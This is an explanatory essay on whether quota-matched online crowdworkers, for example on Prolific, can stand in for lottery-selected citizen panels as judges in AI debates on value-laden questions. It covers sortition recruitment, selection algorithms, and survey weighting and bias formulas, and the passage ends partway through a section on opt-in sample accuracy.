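# Online crowdworkers as substitutes for representative citizen judges in AI debates

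## What citizen judges are for, and what a cheaper sample must preserve

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to check directly. Each system can win by pointing out flaws in the other's answer, and a judge may recognise a flaw that they would never have found alone. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

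Experimenters have mostly tried debate on questions with a known answer, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Many decisions have no known answer because they depend on contested values, and the judges of such questions have to represent somebody, normally the public. These judges can be citizens drawn by lot. A much cheaper option is to pay a few hundred people on an online platform and match them to the census on age, sex and perhaps a few other traits. Whether these crowdworkers can replace the citizens depends on what purpose the citizens were meant to serve.

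### One debate, from question to verdict

In an invented case, a regional health authority has £10 million left in its budget. It can buy a new drug for 40 children with a rare, fatal disease, at £250,000 each, or pay for 1,000 hip replacements, at £10,000 each, for older people waiting in pain. It puts the choice to an AI debate.

In the debate game described by Irving and colleagues, both AI systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each system chooses the statements most likely to persuade the judge. The two systems may give the same answer in the original version, but later experimenters have usually assigned them opposite sides.

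Here the first debater argues for the drug, saying that it gives each child about two more years and that there is no alternative. The second argues for the hip operations. It quotes the trial report, which found the two-year gain only in children who started treatment before their first birthday, and adds that 30 of the 40 children are older than that. The judge can read the quotation, so the first debater concedes the figure and argues instead that even a few more months matter more to a child who will die before starting school than easier walking does to a seventy-year-old. Both sides run out of arguments after the second replies that a thousand people who cannot sleep or climb their own stairs count too, and that some of them will also die before the next budget.

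On the trial, the debate worked as its inventors hoped, because a misleading claim lost to a correction that the judge could check. In the closing exchange, careful readers will still disagree, since no document settles how to weigh prolonging a short life against making many lives less painful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, accepts that some disagreements about what is good would persist even among people with unlimited knowledge and time to think. Most questions about contested values likewise combine a factual part that argument can clear up with a part that it cannot.

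With many judges, the result is a verdict share, the proportion who side with a given debater. If 270 of 500 judges prefer the hip operations, the verdict share for that side is 54 per cent. Carro and colleagues, who ran debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, call nearly the same measure the win rate, where 0.5 means the two debaters are equally persuasive. Their judge was a language model instructed to stay objective, so the question of whom it represented did not arise.

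Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, and its consultant argued for the right answer half the time. The hospital question has no right answer, so some judges would hear only the case for the drug and others only the case for the hips. The comparison can still show how far a verdict depends on which side a judge happened to hear.

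### Why the judges matter more without an answer key

An answer key lets a researcher detect a bad pool of judges. Rahman and colleagues used only claims that experts had checked against journal articles, so anyone could count the judges' errors before and after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also arranged for about half their judges to start from a correct belief and half from an incorrect one, so that nobody could mistake prior knowledge for an effect of the debate.

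Neither device works in the hospital case. Nobody can recruit 250 people who start out right about hip replacements and 250 who start out wrong. The natural target is the public's own split of views, which a researcher with a convenience sample does not know. Suppose one pool of judges gives 54 per cent to hip replacements and another gives 54 per cent to the drug. Without the answer key that a factual claim would have, the only ground for preferring one pool is some reason to think that it resembles the people in whose name the authority asked, and that reason has to come from how the judges were recruited.

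Irving and colleagues explain their game with an example that avoids this difficulty, the question of where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other Bali; the first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge is the traveller, whose own preferences are the standard, so an answer that satisfies the traveller on accurate information is more or less the right one. In the hospital case, no single person's preferences are the standard. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explicitly sets this problem aside and considers only one person's values, on the grounds that doing so is hard enough already. Irving and colleagues conceded that one could believe in debate for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still be sceptical of it on complex moral questions, and they listed experiments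 on value judgements among the work to be done.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority of several randomly chosen judges may do better than one. For questions of fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if the judges err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

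For the part of a question that turns on values, "right" has no agreed meaning and the sum to watch is another one:

observed share − public's share = (pool's share − public's share) + chance error

When opinion is split nearly evenly, chance error stays within about 4 percentage points 95% of the time with 500 judges, and within about 1.4 points with 5,000. Recruiting more people from the same pool does not shrink the term in brackets.

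A bias in the pool can also spread to the models trained on its verdicts. In the original proposal, the debaters learn from the verdicts which arguments win. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict the judges' decisions and using it to decide most debates. If the pool undervalues children, or hips, the predictor will learn to do the same in debates that no person reads, and the debaters will learn to tailor their arguments to that bias.

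### Four kinds of sample

In a probability sample, as Brick (2014) defines it, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, and any inference from the sample to the population depends on those chances. If the region has two million adults and the authority draws 2,000 names at random from a complete register, each adult has one chance in a thousand of being invited. Many of those invited will decline. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, warn that low response can bring back the selection bias that random invitation is meant to avoid, though they still regard random invitation as the best method available.

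Sortition means choosing a panel's members by lottery from the population, usually with demographic balancing among those who accept. A local authority might write to thousands of residents at random, then draw 40 from those willing so that the panel matches the population by age and district. If the 40 then learn about the issue, discuss it and make recommendations, they form a citizens' assembly. The invitations go to a probability sample, but the panel itself isn't strictly one, because nobody knows how likely any given resident was to accept.

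An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up to take studies. No one can state the chance that a particular resident belongs to it, and for a resident who has never heard of the platform, that chance is in practice zero. Many vendors also treat their selection method as proprietary and do not discuss it with the client, according to Bailey and Brick.

A quota-matched sample is an opt-in sample that the researcher fills until chosen traits match the population's proportions. If 24 per cent of the region's adults are over 65, a study with 500 places closes to that age group once 120 of them have joined. The practice is old in market research, and the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (2010), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes it as standard with online panels too. A quota sets how many judges are over 65 but not which people over 65 take part.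 On a survey platform, they will be people who are comfortable online and have time to spare, and perhaps seldom people in too much pain to sit at a desk for an hour.

Crowdworkers are people who complete small online tasks or studies for pay. For years, many of them worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace Amazon launched in 2005 for tasks, including surveys, that people could do and computers could not. Most tasks paid a few cents, and Amazon at one point counted more than 500,000 workers, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Amazon permanently closed the service on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Older studies of crowdworkers rely heavily on it, but researchers can no longer recruit judges there.

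Prolific is a platform on which researchers post studies, set conditions for who may enter, and pay those who finish. Rahman and colleagues used it to recruit their judges. They surveyed the beliefs of 650 candidates and kept 68, of whom 34 held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics. That mix suited a study of how prior belief affects judgement, but it did not represent the public. Researchers can also use Prolific to fill quotas for age and sex, so readers learn very little about a sample from knowing only that it was recruited there.

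### Three purposes of a citizen panel

The health authority may want to use the judges to estimate what share of the region's adults would side with each debater if they all read this debate under the same conditions. The judges' failings don't harm this estimate as long as the public shares them to the same degree. If a third of the region's adults would skim the transcript, a third of the judges in a good sample would skim it too.

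The aim may instead be a competent reading of the arguments, in which case every judge who skims makes the sample worse. The verdict should then show which case holds up with people who take in the correction about the trial, notice what went unanswered, and can change their minds. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats debate as an amplifier that would help strong judges reach better answers than they could alone but reinforce the biases of weak ones. It suggests a threshold between the two, though only as an intuition. The same paper cautions that filtering judges for ability may bias who gets to judge. If careful readers happen to favour the hip operations, selecting them raises the share of verdicts for the hips and makes that share a poor estimate of the public's view.

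Or the authority may want a decision with some public legitimacy, one that the parents of the 40 children would have some reason to accept even if they lost. That legitimacy depends on facts outside the transcript, such as whether any resident could have been selected for the panel and whether a public body convened it and committed to responding to its decision.

A single sample can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose 500 quota-matched crowdworkers give the hip operations 54 per cent, and the whole region would have given them 53 after reading the same debate. That is an excellent estimate. Now suppose that 200 of the crowdworkers, when asked, cannot say which children the two-year gain applied to. The estimate is still good if the region would have been equally inattentive, but the result fails as a reading because those 200 may have credited all 40 children with a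 benefit that only 10 would get. As a decision, the result has no more authority than any other paid survey, and the parents could fairly question the crowdworkers' right to make it.

Forty residents chosen by sortition, who have two weekends to study the debate and can question a doctor, have the opposite profile. They probably read the debate well, and they have some claim to speak for the region. But even if they were a perfect random draw, chance error alone would be about 15 percentage points either way, and after two weekends of study they no longer resemble a public that hasn't studied the issue. A 22 to 18 vote among them is therefore very weak evidence of how the region would vote.

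### Where a substitute can go wrong

Between the public and a crowdworker's recorded verdict there are five stages at which the resemblance can break down.

- Joining: the people who sign up to a platform may weigh the children against the hips differently from the people who never would.
- Balancing: quotas can match the sample to the region on age and sex and leave it lopsided on something closer to the verdict, such as having a relative on the waiting list.
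- Attending: a judge who earns a fixed fee per task gains by finishing early, and may vote without having read the correction about the trial.
- Repeating: someone who takes studies every day brings habits to the debate, such as guessing what the researcher hopes to find, that a citizen on a first panel does not have.
- Delegating to a model: a judge can paste the debate into a chatbot and submit its choice, and the researcher then counts a language model's verdict as a citizen's.

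## Recruiting judges: who joins by lottery and who joins through a platform

A lottery organiser invites people selected at random and recruits from those who agree, whereas a researcher using a platform recruits from people who have already signed up. Judges are volunteers in both cases, so how closely they resemble the public depends on who volunteers and how far the organiser can correct for any imbalance afterwards.

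### From letter to seat

Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly that six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019 to advise on reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions, recruited its members by lottery. Parliament began sending out 30,000 letters on 6 November 2019, according to the assembly's published figures. Four-fifths of the addresses came at random from the Royal Mail's list of UK households, and the rest at random from the most deprived areas on that list, where organisers expect fewer replies. Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at one of those addresses could volunteer, except politicians, their staff and party employees. Volunteers confirmed that they were free on the dates and answered a few questions about themselves, including how concerned they were about climate change.

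The letters drew 1,748 volunteers, a response rate of 5.8 per cent. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* gives 3 to 7 per cent as the usual range for British assemblies. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits such panels, then used a computer to pick 110 of the volunteers, at most one per household. The panel had to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. Five of the 110 places went to extra members from groups that were very small or likely to drop out.

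Some of the 110 withdrew before the start, and the organisers replaced them from a reserve list. On the first weekend 108 people arrived, and a reserve replaced one who left soon afterwards. The assembly met over six weekends, the last three online because of Covid-19, and 103 members attended the final one. Very few people left after joining, and nearly all the loss came earlier, when people didn't reply to the invitation letter.

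The 5.8 per cent response rate overstates how many eligible people volunteered, because each letter goes to a household and most households contain more than one eligible person. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimate that the 30,000 letters reached 60,000 eligible people. The 1,715 volunteers in their data are 2.9 per cent of that number. Practitioners told them that 2 to 5 per cent is typical. Rates from two assemblies are comparable only if both count letters or both count people.

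The number of volunteers per seat varies widely between panels. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) uses data from ten panels run by six organisations in Europe and North America. One Healthy Democracy panel had 239 volunteers for 30 seats, while a Nexus panel in Germany had 342 for 170, so about half of them got in. Climate Assembly UK had about 16 volunteers per seat. The smaller the surplus, the less room the organiser has to balance the panel, and the closer it comes to taking whoever replied.

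At the usual British response rates, the health authority in the hospital case could expect 300 to 700 volunteers for its 40 seats if it posted 10,000 letters.

### Who accepts, and what keeps others away

Organisers have data on the people who reply to the invitation letter but not on those who ignore it. The 2020 study therefore compared the Climate Assembly volunteers with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, who represented the population, and estimated how likely each type of person was to accept. Education had the strongest effect, with highly educated people accepting more often. Older, urban, male and non-white people also accepted more often, but these effects were smaller. The type of person in the pool least likely to accept had an estimated 0.78 per cent chance of doing so.

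The same estimates give a rough idea of how much refusal is unrelated to such traits. In the model, people may refuse for reasons connected with particular traits, such as age or education, or for general reasons unconnected with any of them. Someone with no trait-related reason to refuse would still accept only 8.8 per cent of the time, because of the general reasons. These plausibly include work, caring duties, fear of speaking in a group and lack of interest, but the model does not separate their effects. The 8.8 per cent figure is an estimate that depends on the model's assumption that the reasons operate independently.

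Interest in the subject strongly affects who volunteers. Only four of the volunteers said that climate change did not concern them at all, while a proportional panel would have needed six or seven such members. If such people made up the same share of those invited as of the population, about 3,500 of them were invited and about 0.1 per cent volunteered, against 2.9 per cent overall. Seating all four would still have left the group short, so no method of drawing names could have fixed this. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have sent many more letters. In the end the assembly had three members from this group, 2.8 per cent against 5 per cent of the public, and filled the gap with people who were "not very concerned", who took 14.8 per cent of the seats against 9 per cent of the public.

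The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit led its researchers to a similar view. Their impact case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, uses the recruitment data to argue that organisers should balance a panel on attitudes to the topic as well as on demographics. A letter about the £10 million would presumably attract people with a personal stake in the decision, such as parents of sick children and people with hip problems.

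Organisers try to lower the practical barriers to taking part. Climate Assembly UK paid each member £150 per weekend, which nobody turned down, and covered travel, hotel rooms and meals, as well as childcare and the cost of bringing a carer where members needed them. The assembly did not compare households that got this offer with households that got a worse one, so its effect on acceptances is unknown. Childcare presumably matters a great deal to single parents but would not persuade someone who finds the subject dull. Even with this support, only about six people volunteered for every hundred letters sent. Home visits to households that did not reply could in principle reach people who never open official post, but would do little to persuade those who had read the letter and decided against it.

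### What the draw can equalise

The volunteers are unrepresentative of the population, so a simple random draw from them would produce an unrepresentative panel. Organisers therefore set quotas and draw within them. Suppose half the region's adults have a degree, and the authority is recruiting a panel of 60 by sending 10,000 letters to adults with degrees and 10,000 to adults without.

| | Without a degree | With a degree |
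|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptances | 200 | 600 |
| Seats | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of a seat for someone who accepts | 15% | 5% |
| Average chance of a seat per letter | 0.3% | 0.3% |

This selection gives people with and without degrees the same chance of a seat, counted from the invitation letter. People without a degree were a third as likely to accept, so those who did have three times the chance of being selected, which looks unfair if only the volunteers are compared. A plain draw of 60 from all 800 volunteers would give everyone who accepted a 7.5 per cent chance. But the average chance per letter would then be 0.15 per cent for people without a degree and 0.45 per cent for graduates, and the panel would have about 15 members without degrees and 45 with them.

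The 0.3 per cent is an average over each group, and chances within a group can vary widely. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 people without a degree would never accept, and that the other 1,000 each accept with a probability of 20 per cent. That also gives 200 acceptances. Each of the willing 1,000 then has a 3 per cent chance of a seat when the letter goes out (20 per cent of 15 per cent), and the other 9,000 have no chance. All 30 seats go to the willing tenth of the group, so if the other nine-tenths think differently about the children and the hips, the panel's answers won't reveal the difference.

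The arithmetic is easy with one quota, but real panels have between four and eight sets of quotas, and every volunteer counts towards all of them. Even finding a panel that meets every quota is a hard computing problem. The Sortition Foundation's older program, which the researchers call LEGACY, filled seats one at a time, picking at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later on. This usually produced a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. In the largest of the ten pools, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4 per cent, while the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent.

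The replacement, LEXIMIN, sets each volunteer's chance of selection before the draw. The program lists panels that meet every quota and assigns each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It keeps adding valid panels to the list and recalculating until no further panel would improve the chances, then draws one panel using the final probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The volunteers with very low chances under LEGACY were those with many over-represented traits, the kinds of people who volunteer most readily.

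A draw of this kind can also take place in public. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* describes an assembly in Michigan for which the researchers turned LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits that selected one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them. This openness is useful to an authority that will have to explain its decision to the parents of 40 children.

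LEXIMIN makes the chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, but only among the people who volunteered. Without quotas, it would give each of the 800 volunteers in the example above the same 7.5 per cent chance, which is the plain draw with its surplus of graduates. Only the quotas bring the panel closer to the makeup of the public.

The 2020 method aims at equality across the whole population instead. Write q for the probability that a given person accepts when invited. The method then selects volunteers in proportion to 1/q:

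chance of a seat for a volunteer = seats × (1/q) ÷ (sum of 1/q over all volunteers)

If people of a volunteer's type accept the invitation one time in a hundred, that volunteer represents a hundred invited people, so adding up these figures for all the volunteers gives roughly the number of people invited. Climate Assembly UK invited 60,000 people and had 110 seats. A volunteer whose probability of accepting, q, was 0.78 per cent would get a seat about 23 per cent of the time, and one with an average q of 2.9 per cent about 6 per cent of the time. Multiplying each volunteer's chance of a seat by their q gives about 0.18 per cent in both cases, which is 110 divided by 60,000. Everyone invited therefore had the same chance of a seat before deciding whether to reply.

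The researchers tested this on an artificial population of 60 million, in which they knew every person's q because they had set it. Their method gave everyone very nearly the same overall chance of a seat. The Sortition Foundation's older program gave some types of people less than half the fair chance and others 1.3 times the fair chance. People with several traits associated with low acceptance fared especially badly under the older program.

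All of this depends on q being above zero for everyone, and the 2020 paper concedes that it can guarantee nothing to people who are certain to refuse. The method also needs a good estimate of each q. It bases these estimates on recorded traits, so two people with the same age, sex, education and address type get the same value even if one loves public meetings and the other would never attend one. The paper adds that most of the public may not understand the statistics behind the estimates. LEXIMIN needs only the volunteers' answers and the quotas, and by June 2021 the Sortition Foundation alone had used it for more than 40 panels.

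*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a reply to the LEXIMIN paper on the pro-lottery blog Equality by Lot, describes the usual volunteers as very unrepresentative and questions whether quotas compensate for this. The hypothetical 9,000 refusers and the four real volunteers who did not care about the climate both support doubt about how much quotas correct. Even so, a panel drawn with quotas on education and attitude is a good deal closer to the public than the full group of people who volunteer.

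### How a study fills on Prolific

Prolific participants sign up themselves rather than being drawn from a register. According to Prolific, people hear of the platform mainly by word of mouth, including on social media. In its early days, from 2014, it also handed out flyers on university campuses, and until March 2019 it paid participants for referring friends.

Someone who signs up to Prolific usually goes onto a waiting list. Prolific admits people based on which demographic groups and kinds of expertise researchers currently need, not on how long they have waited, so one applicant may wait hours and another many months, according to its help page *What is the sign-up waitlist?*. Prolific is therefore balancing its pool before any researcher sets a quota, but it balances the pool to meet researchers' demand, which may not match the census.

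Applicants then go through an identity check. Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide* requires a valid photo document such as a passport or driving licence, a mobile number from the applicant's country of residence, and a PayPal account in exactly the same name. The applicant must be in that country at the time and must not use software that disguises their location. Support staff cannot make exceptions to these rules, which keep out impostors but also exclude anyone who has only a landline and people without valid photo ID, such as a pensioner whose passport has expired and who no longer drives.

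After joining, participants answer questions about themselves. Researchers use the answers as filters, so a study for adults in one country appears only to people whose answers match. Prolific's software spreads access among eligible people, and someone who has completed many studies recently may see fewer new ones for a while, according to its *How are studies distributed*. Places then go to whoever takes them first. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* warns researchers that when several filters shrink the eligible group, the system may prioritize speed over spreading access evenly.

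Places on a platform can fill quickly, so who joins depends partly on when a study is launched. In *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?*, Prolific estimates that a study with about 100 places and broad criteria typically fills in two to two and a half hours. The same page says that a Monday morning launch will draw more shift workers, students and people without paid work than a launch that evening. Places can also disappear between the moment a participant sees a study and the moment they click on it, according to Prolific's *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?*. A hospital porter on an early shift could be eligible for the debate about the £10 million and have strong views on it, but never know that it existed. Releasing the places in batches, at different hours and on different days, is an easy partial remedy.

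People who see the study can read its description, compare its pay and expected length with those of other studies, and decide whether to take part. Prolific says researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour. When participants finish, the researcher reviews their submissions, approves them and pays.

### Who is in the pool

By April 2026, Prolific had more than 245,000 participants active in the previous 90 days, according to the company's *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026). They live in dozens of countries, but even if all of them lived in Britain, they would be less than 1 per cent of its adults. The pool had grown by 21.7 per cent in one quarter, so a description of its members goes out of date quickly.

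In summer 2018, Prolific said that a study with broad criteria would get slightly more women than men, and a younger and more educated group than the population. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, later found more than twice as many women as men on the platform in the United States. A pool that grows by word of mouth can also change suddenly. After a TikTok video about Prolific went viral, so many young women joined that men made up less than a quarter of participants in some studies, and the company offered to credit its fees to the researchers affected, according to Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok*. Researchers can now balance a study by sex when they set it up, but this doesn't balance it by whether participants watch TikTok.

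Some groups are missing or underrepresented on the platform. People who are offline or under 18 cannot take part, though Climate Assembly UK seated members from the age of 16. Those who rarely use the internet are unlikely to hear of the platform or check it regularly for new studies. Prolific says that people with little schooling are scarcer among its participants than in the population, and its ready-made representative samples did not yet balance for education when it described their limits. The company also acknowledges that these samples do not fully represent people who never use research platforms. Tang and her co-authors add that American participants know more about technology than the public does, which could matter when they judge an argument between two AI systems.

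The older people on crowdsourcing platforms are not a cross-section of their age group. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) looked at Prolific and Mechanical Turk and concluded that the older adults available there were generally healthy, well educated and at ease with technology. This matters little for most studies, but it is close to disqualifying in the hospital case, since the places reserved for over-65s would seldom go to people waiting for a hip replacement.

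### How strongly each route selects

Both routes end with volunteers, and a small minority of the public at that. How far this distorts a verdict follows from a simple identity:

joiners' share − public's share = proportion who did not join × (joiners' share − non-joiners' share)

Suppose 58 per cent of people who join would side with the hip operations, compared with 50 per cent of people who don't. If 2.9 per cent join, as in Climate Assembly UK, support among joiners is 7.8 points higher than among the public. If less than 1 per cent join, as on Prolific, the gap is between 7.9 and 8 points. A lottery's higher participation rate therefore barely reduces the gap by itself. The gap depends mainly on how much joiners differ from everyone else, and lotteries and platforms have different weaknesses in that respect.

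Members of a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery must give up several weekends, travel, and talk to strangers about a subject announced in advance. These demands strongly favor people who are interested in the subject and confident in company, as the near absence of people unconcerned about the climate shows. A debate study on Prolific takes perhaps twenty minutes at home, and a participant may join because it pays decently and happens to be available. The researcher can also describe the task neutrally, as reading two arguments and choosing between them, so that enthusiasts for the topic have less reason to pick it out. The platform therefore probably selects less strongly for interest in the topic than the assembly does.

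The lottery clearly gives more people the chance to take part. Every household on the Royal Mail's list could have received a letter, including those without a computer, and volunteers could reply by telephone. The organisers also know how many letters they sent and to what sort of area, so they can see roughly which groups were less likely to volunteer and write to more of them next time. A researcher on Prolific has no such count, because most of the public were never invited. Joining Prolific also requires an accepted photo document, a PayPal account and an internet connection.

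## Setting quotas and weights: what they repair and what they leave

Researchers can correct the mix of crowdworker judges with quotas during recruitment or with weights afterwards. Weighting means counting some judges more than others so that the sample's known traits match the public's. Both methods need population figures for each trait being corrected. A census supplies these for age, sex and education but not for attitudes.

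### Prolific's representative sample

Prolific offers ready-made quotas, which it calls a representative sample, for studies in the UK and the US. The standard version balances age, sex and ethnicity. A political version replaces ethnicity with party support, and a regional one replaces it with region. As of 2026, none of these versions balances education or socio-economic status, though Prolific says it plans to add both.

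The software divides the population into cells, one for each combination of traits. In the standard version, five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 cells. The software gives each cell one place, then shares out the rest in proportion to the cells' populations, rounding to whole people. This slightly favours small groups when the sample is small. Suppose white women aged 55 and over make up 18 per cent of adults. In a study with 300 places, the smallest number allowed, they would get one place plus 18 per cent of the remaining 250, or 46 in total, where strict proportion would give them 54. In a study with 3,000 places, they would get 532 instead of 540, which hardly matters.

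Within a cell, places fill as they do in any other Prolific study. If some are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can have the software drop their age limits, so that a place meant for an Asian woman in her late forties opens to Asian women of any age. Prolific says that most samples are at least 90 per cent full by then, and that the finished sample usually has an "accuracy" of 95 per cent or more, which is the share of quota requirements that the participants met. In Prolific's example, 1,000 participants have three requirements each and meet 2,880 of the 3,000, giving an accuracy of 96 per cent. A sample could score 100 per cent and still give a badly wrong verdict share, because the score covers only the quota traits.

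The standard version would fit the hospital case poorly. Its oldest age bracket starts at 55, so a 56-year-old office worker can fill a place that is also meant to represent 85-year-olds. The health authority also could not limit the sample to its own residents, because Prolific doesn't let researchers combine a representative sample with its other filters, and the regional version spreads a national sample across the regions. The political version may work better when a question divides people along party lines, because party is then much more closely related to the verdict than ethnicity is. However, the British version puts people who don't intend to vote in the same category as supporters of small parties.

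### Weighting on education

Suppose that 40 per cent of the public are graduates, but 65 per cent of a sample matched on age and sex are. Graduates side with the hip operations 60 per cent of the time and everyone else 40 per cent of the time. Public support for the hip operations is then 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 40 = 48 per cent. Support in the sample is 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 53 per cent, so the sample picks a different winner from the public.

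Weighting repairs this imbalance by counting each graduate as 0.40 ÷ 0.65 = 0.62 of a judge and each non-graduate as 0.60 ÷ 0.35 = 1.71 judges. The two groups then contribute in the same proportions as in the public, and the weighted share is 48 per cent.

But the repair works only if the non-graduates in the sample think like non-graduates in general. Those who spend their evenings taking part in academic studies may well think differently. Suppose they side with the hips 48 per cent of the time instead of 40.

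| Share for the hip operations | Sample's non-graduates are typical (40%) | Sample's non-graduates are untypical (48%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 48% | 48% |
| Sample, unweighted | 53% | 55.8% |
| Sample, weighted on education | 48% | 52.8% |

In the right-hand column, weighting removes 3 points of error and leaves 4.8. The remaining error is the 8-point error among the sample's non-graduates multiplied by non-graduates' share of the public, 0.60. A quota would leave the same error. If the researcher recruited exactly 60 per cent non-graduates from the same pool, 48 per cent of them would still favour the hips, and the result would still be 52.8.

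Weighting works only if, among people who share the traits used for weighting, those who joined hold the same views as those who didn't. The researcher can't check this from the sample, which contains only people who joined. In both columns of the table, the weighted sample is exactly 40 per cent graduates, so the two look equally representative.

Using more traits makes the condition easier to meet. If the non-graduates in the sample are untypical because they are younger or more left-wing, weighting on age and party within each level of education will bring the figure closer to 48. A trait helps only if it is related to both joining and the verdict, so matching the sample on region does nothing for a question on which all regions agree. Each extra trait also divides the sample into smaller groups, so eventually a few people represent millions.

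Weights also increase chance error, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. With the weights above, 500 judges give an estimate about as precise as 390 unweighted judges would. This loss of precision is modest compared with the 5 points of bias removed, but it would be much larger if only 5 per cent of the sample were non-graduates.

### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

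Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any unweighted sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here the error is the share of the sample siding with the hips minus the share of the public doing so, and f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, is 0.5 when the public splits evenly. The correlation ρ is between joining the sample (1 for people who joined, 0 for the rest) and siding with the hips (1 or 0), measured across the whole population.

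A sample average differs from the population average by the covariance between joining and opinion, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), where the last factor is the standard deviation of joining, a variable that is 1 for the fraction f of people who join and 0 for everyone else. Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds however people came to be in the sample, but only if their recorded answers are their real ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) points out that a ρ calculated backwards from a survey's total error also includes measurement errors, such as those from badly worded questions.

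If 1,000 judges are drawn from a country of 50 million adults who split evenly on a question, f is 0.00002 and the middle factor is about 224. If ρ is 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 224 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points.

The effect of a correlation as small as 0.0005 is easier to judge as a head count. There are 25 million people on each side, and the sample contains 556 who favour the hips and 444 who favour the drug. About 22 in every million supporters of the hips joined, compared with about 18 in every million supporters of the drug. A slight difference in temperament or free time between the two groups could produce this gap.

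Across truly random samples, ρ averages zero, and in any one sample it is usually no bigger than about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the population. For 50 million people that is 0.00014, so the correlation in the example is about three and a half times the typical size. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the size of a random sample with the same error as roughly f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ², which here comes to 80 judges, although the researcher paid 1,000.

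With 5,000 judges, the formula gives an error of only 2.5 points if ρ stays the same, but it probably would not. If the platform supplies another 4,000 people with the same mix of opinions as the first 1,000, 55.6 per cent of the sample still favours the hips, and ρ rises to 0.0011.

Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 American election. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those of a random sample of 400. This estimate can't be applied directly to the debate example, because the size of ρ depends on the fraction sampled. With 1,000 judges from 50 million people, it would imply an error of 56 points.

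Matching a sample more finely does not reliably solve the problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's calculation for the 2024 election with the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 American adults. For each adult on a target list that reflects census data, the survey picks the person on the polling company YouGov's panel who is most similar in traits such as gender and race. The matched sample still contained too few Trump voters. After allowing for turnout, ρ was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. In Texas, 4,222 respondents estimated Trump's share about as accurately as 19 randomly chosen people would have, and in Wyoming, 88 respondents did about as well as 17 would have. These state figures include some respondents who did not vote, so they probably exaggerate how much of the error came from who joined.

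The survey's final weights removed most of the shortfall, but they use the actual election result. Chooi did not separate out how much ordinary demographic weights would have removed. Chooi also used the average correlation from the 2016 survey to predict the 2024 error and subtracted that prediction, which cut the typical error in a state's Trump share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the survey's bias was much the same eight years later. Somebody running an AI debate on the £10 million has neither an election result to weight to nor a previous debate in which the public's true answer became known.

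### How far off the estimates are in practice

Only a comparison with known figures can show how much error remains. The usual reference is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), which is somewhat dated, since its interviews took place in June and July 2021. Pew asked 29,937 American adults the same questions, in six samples of about 5,000. Three samples came from panels whose members were invited at random by post, and three came from opt-in providers. Pew compared the weighted answers with 28 benchmarks from government data, on topics such as health, work and voting.

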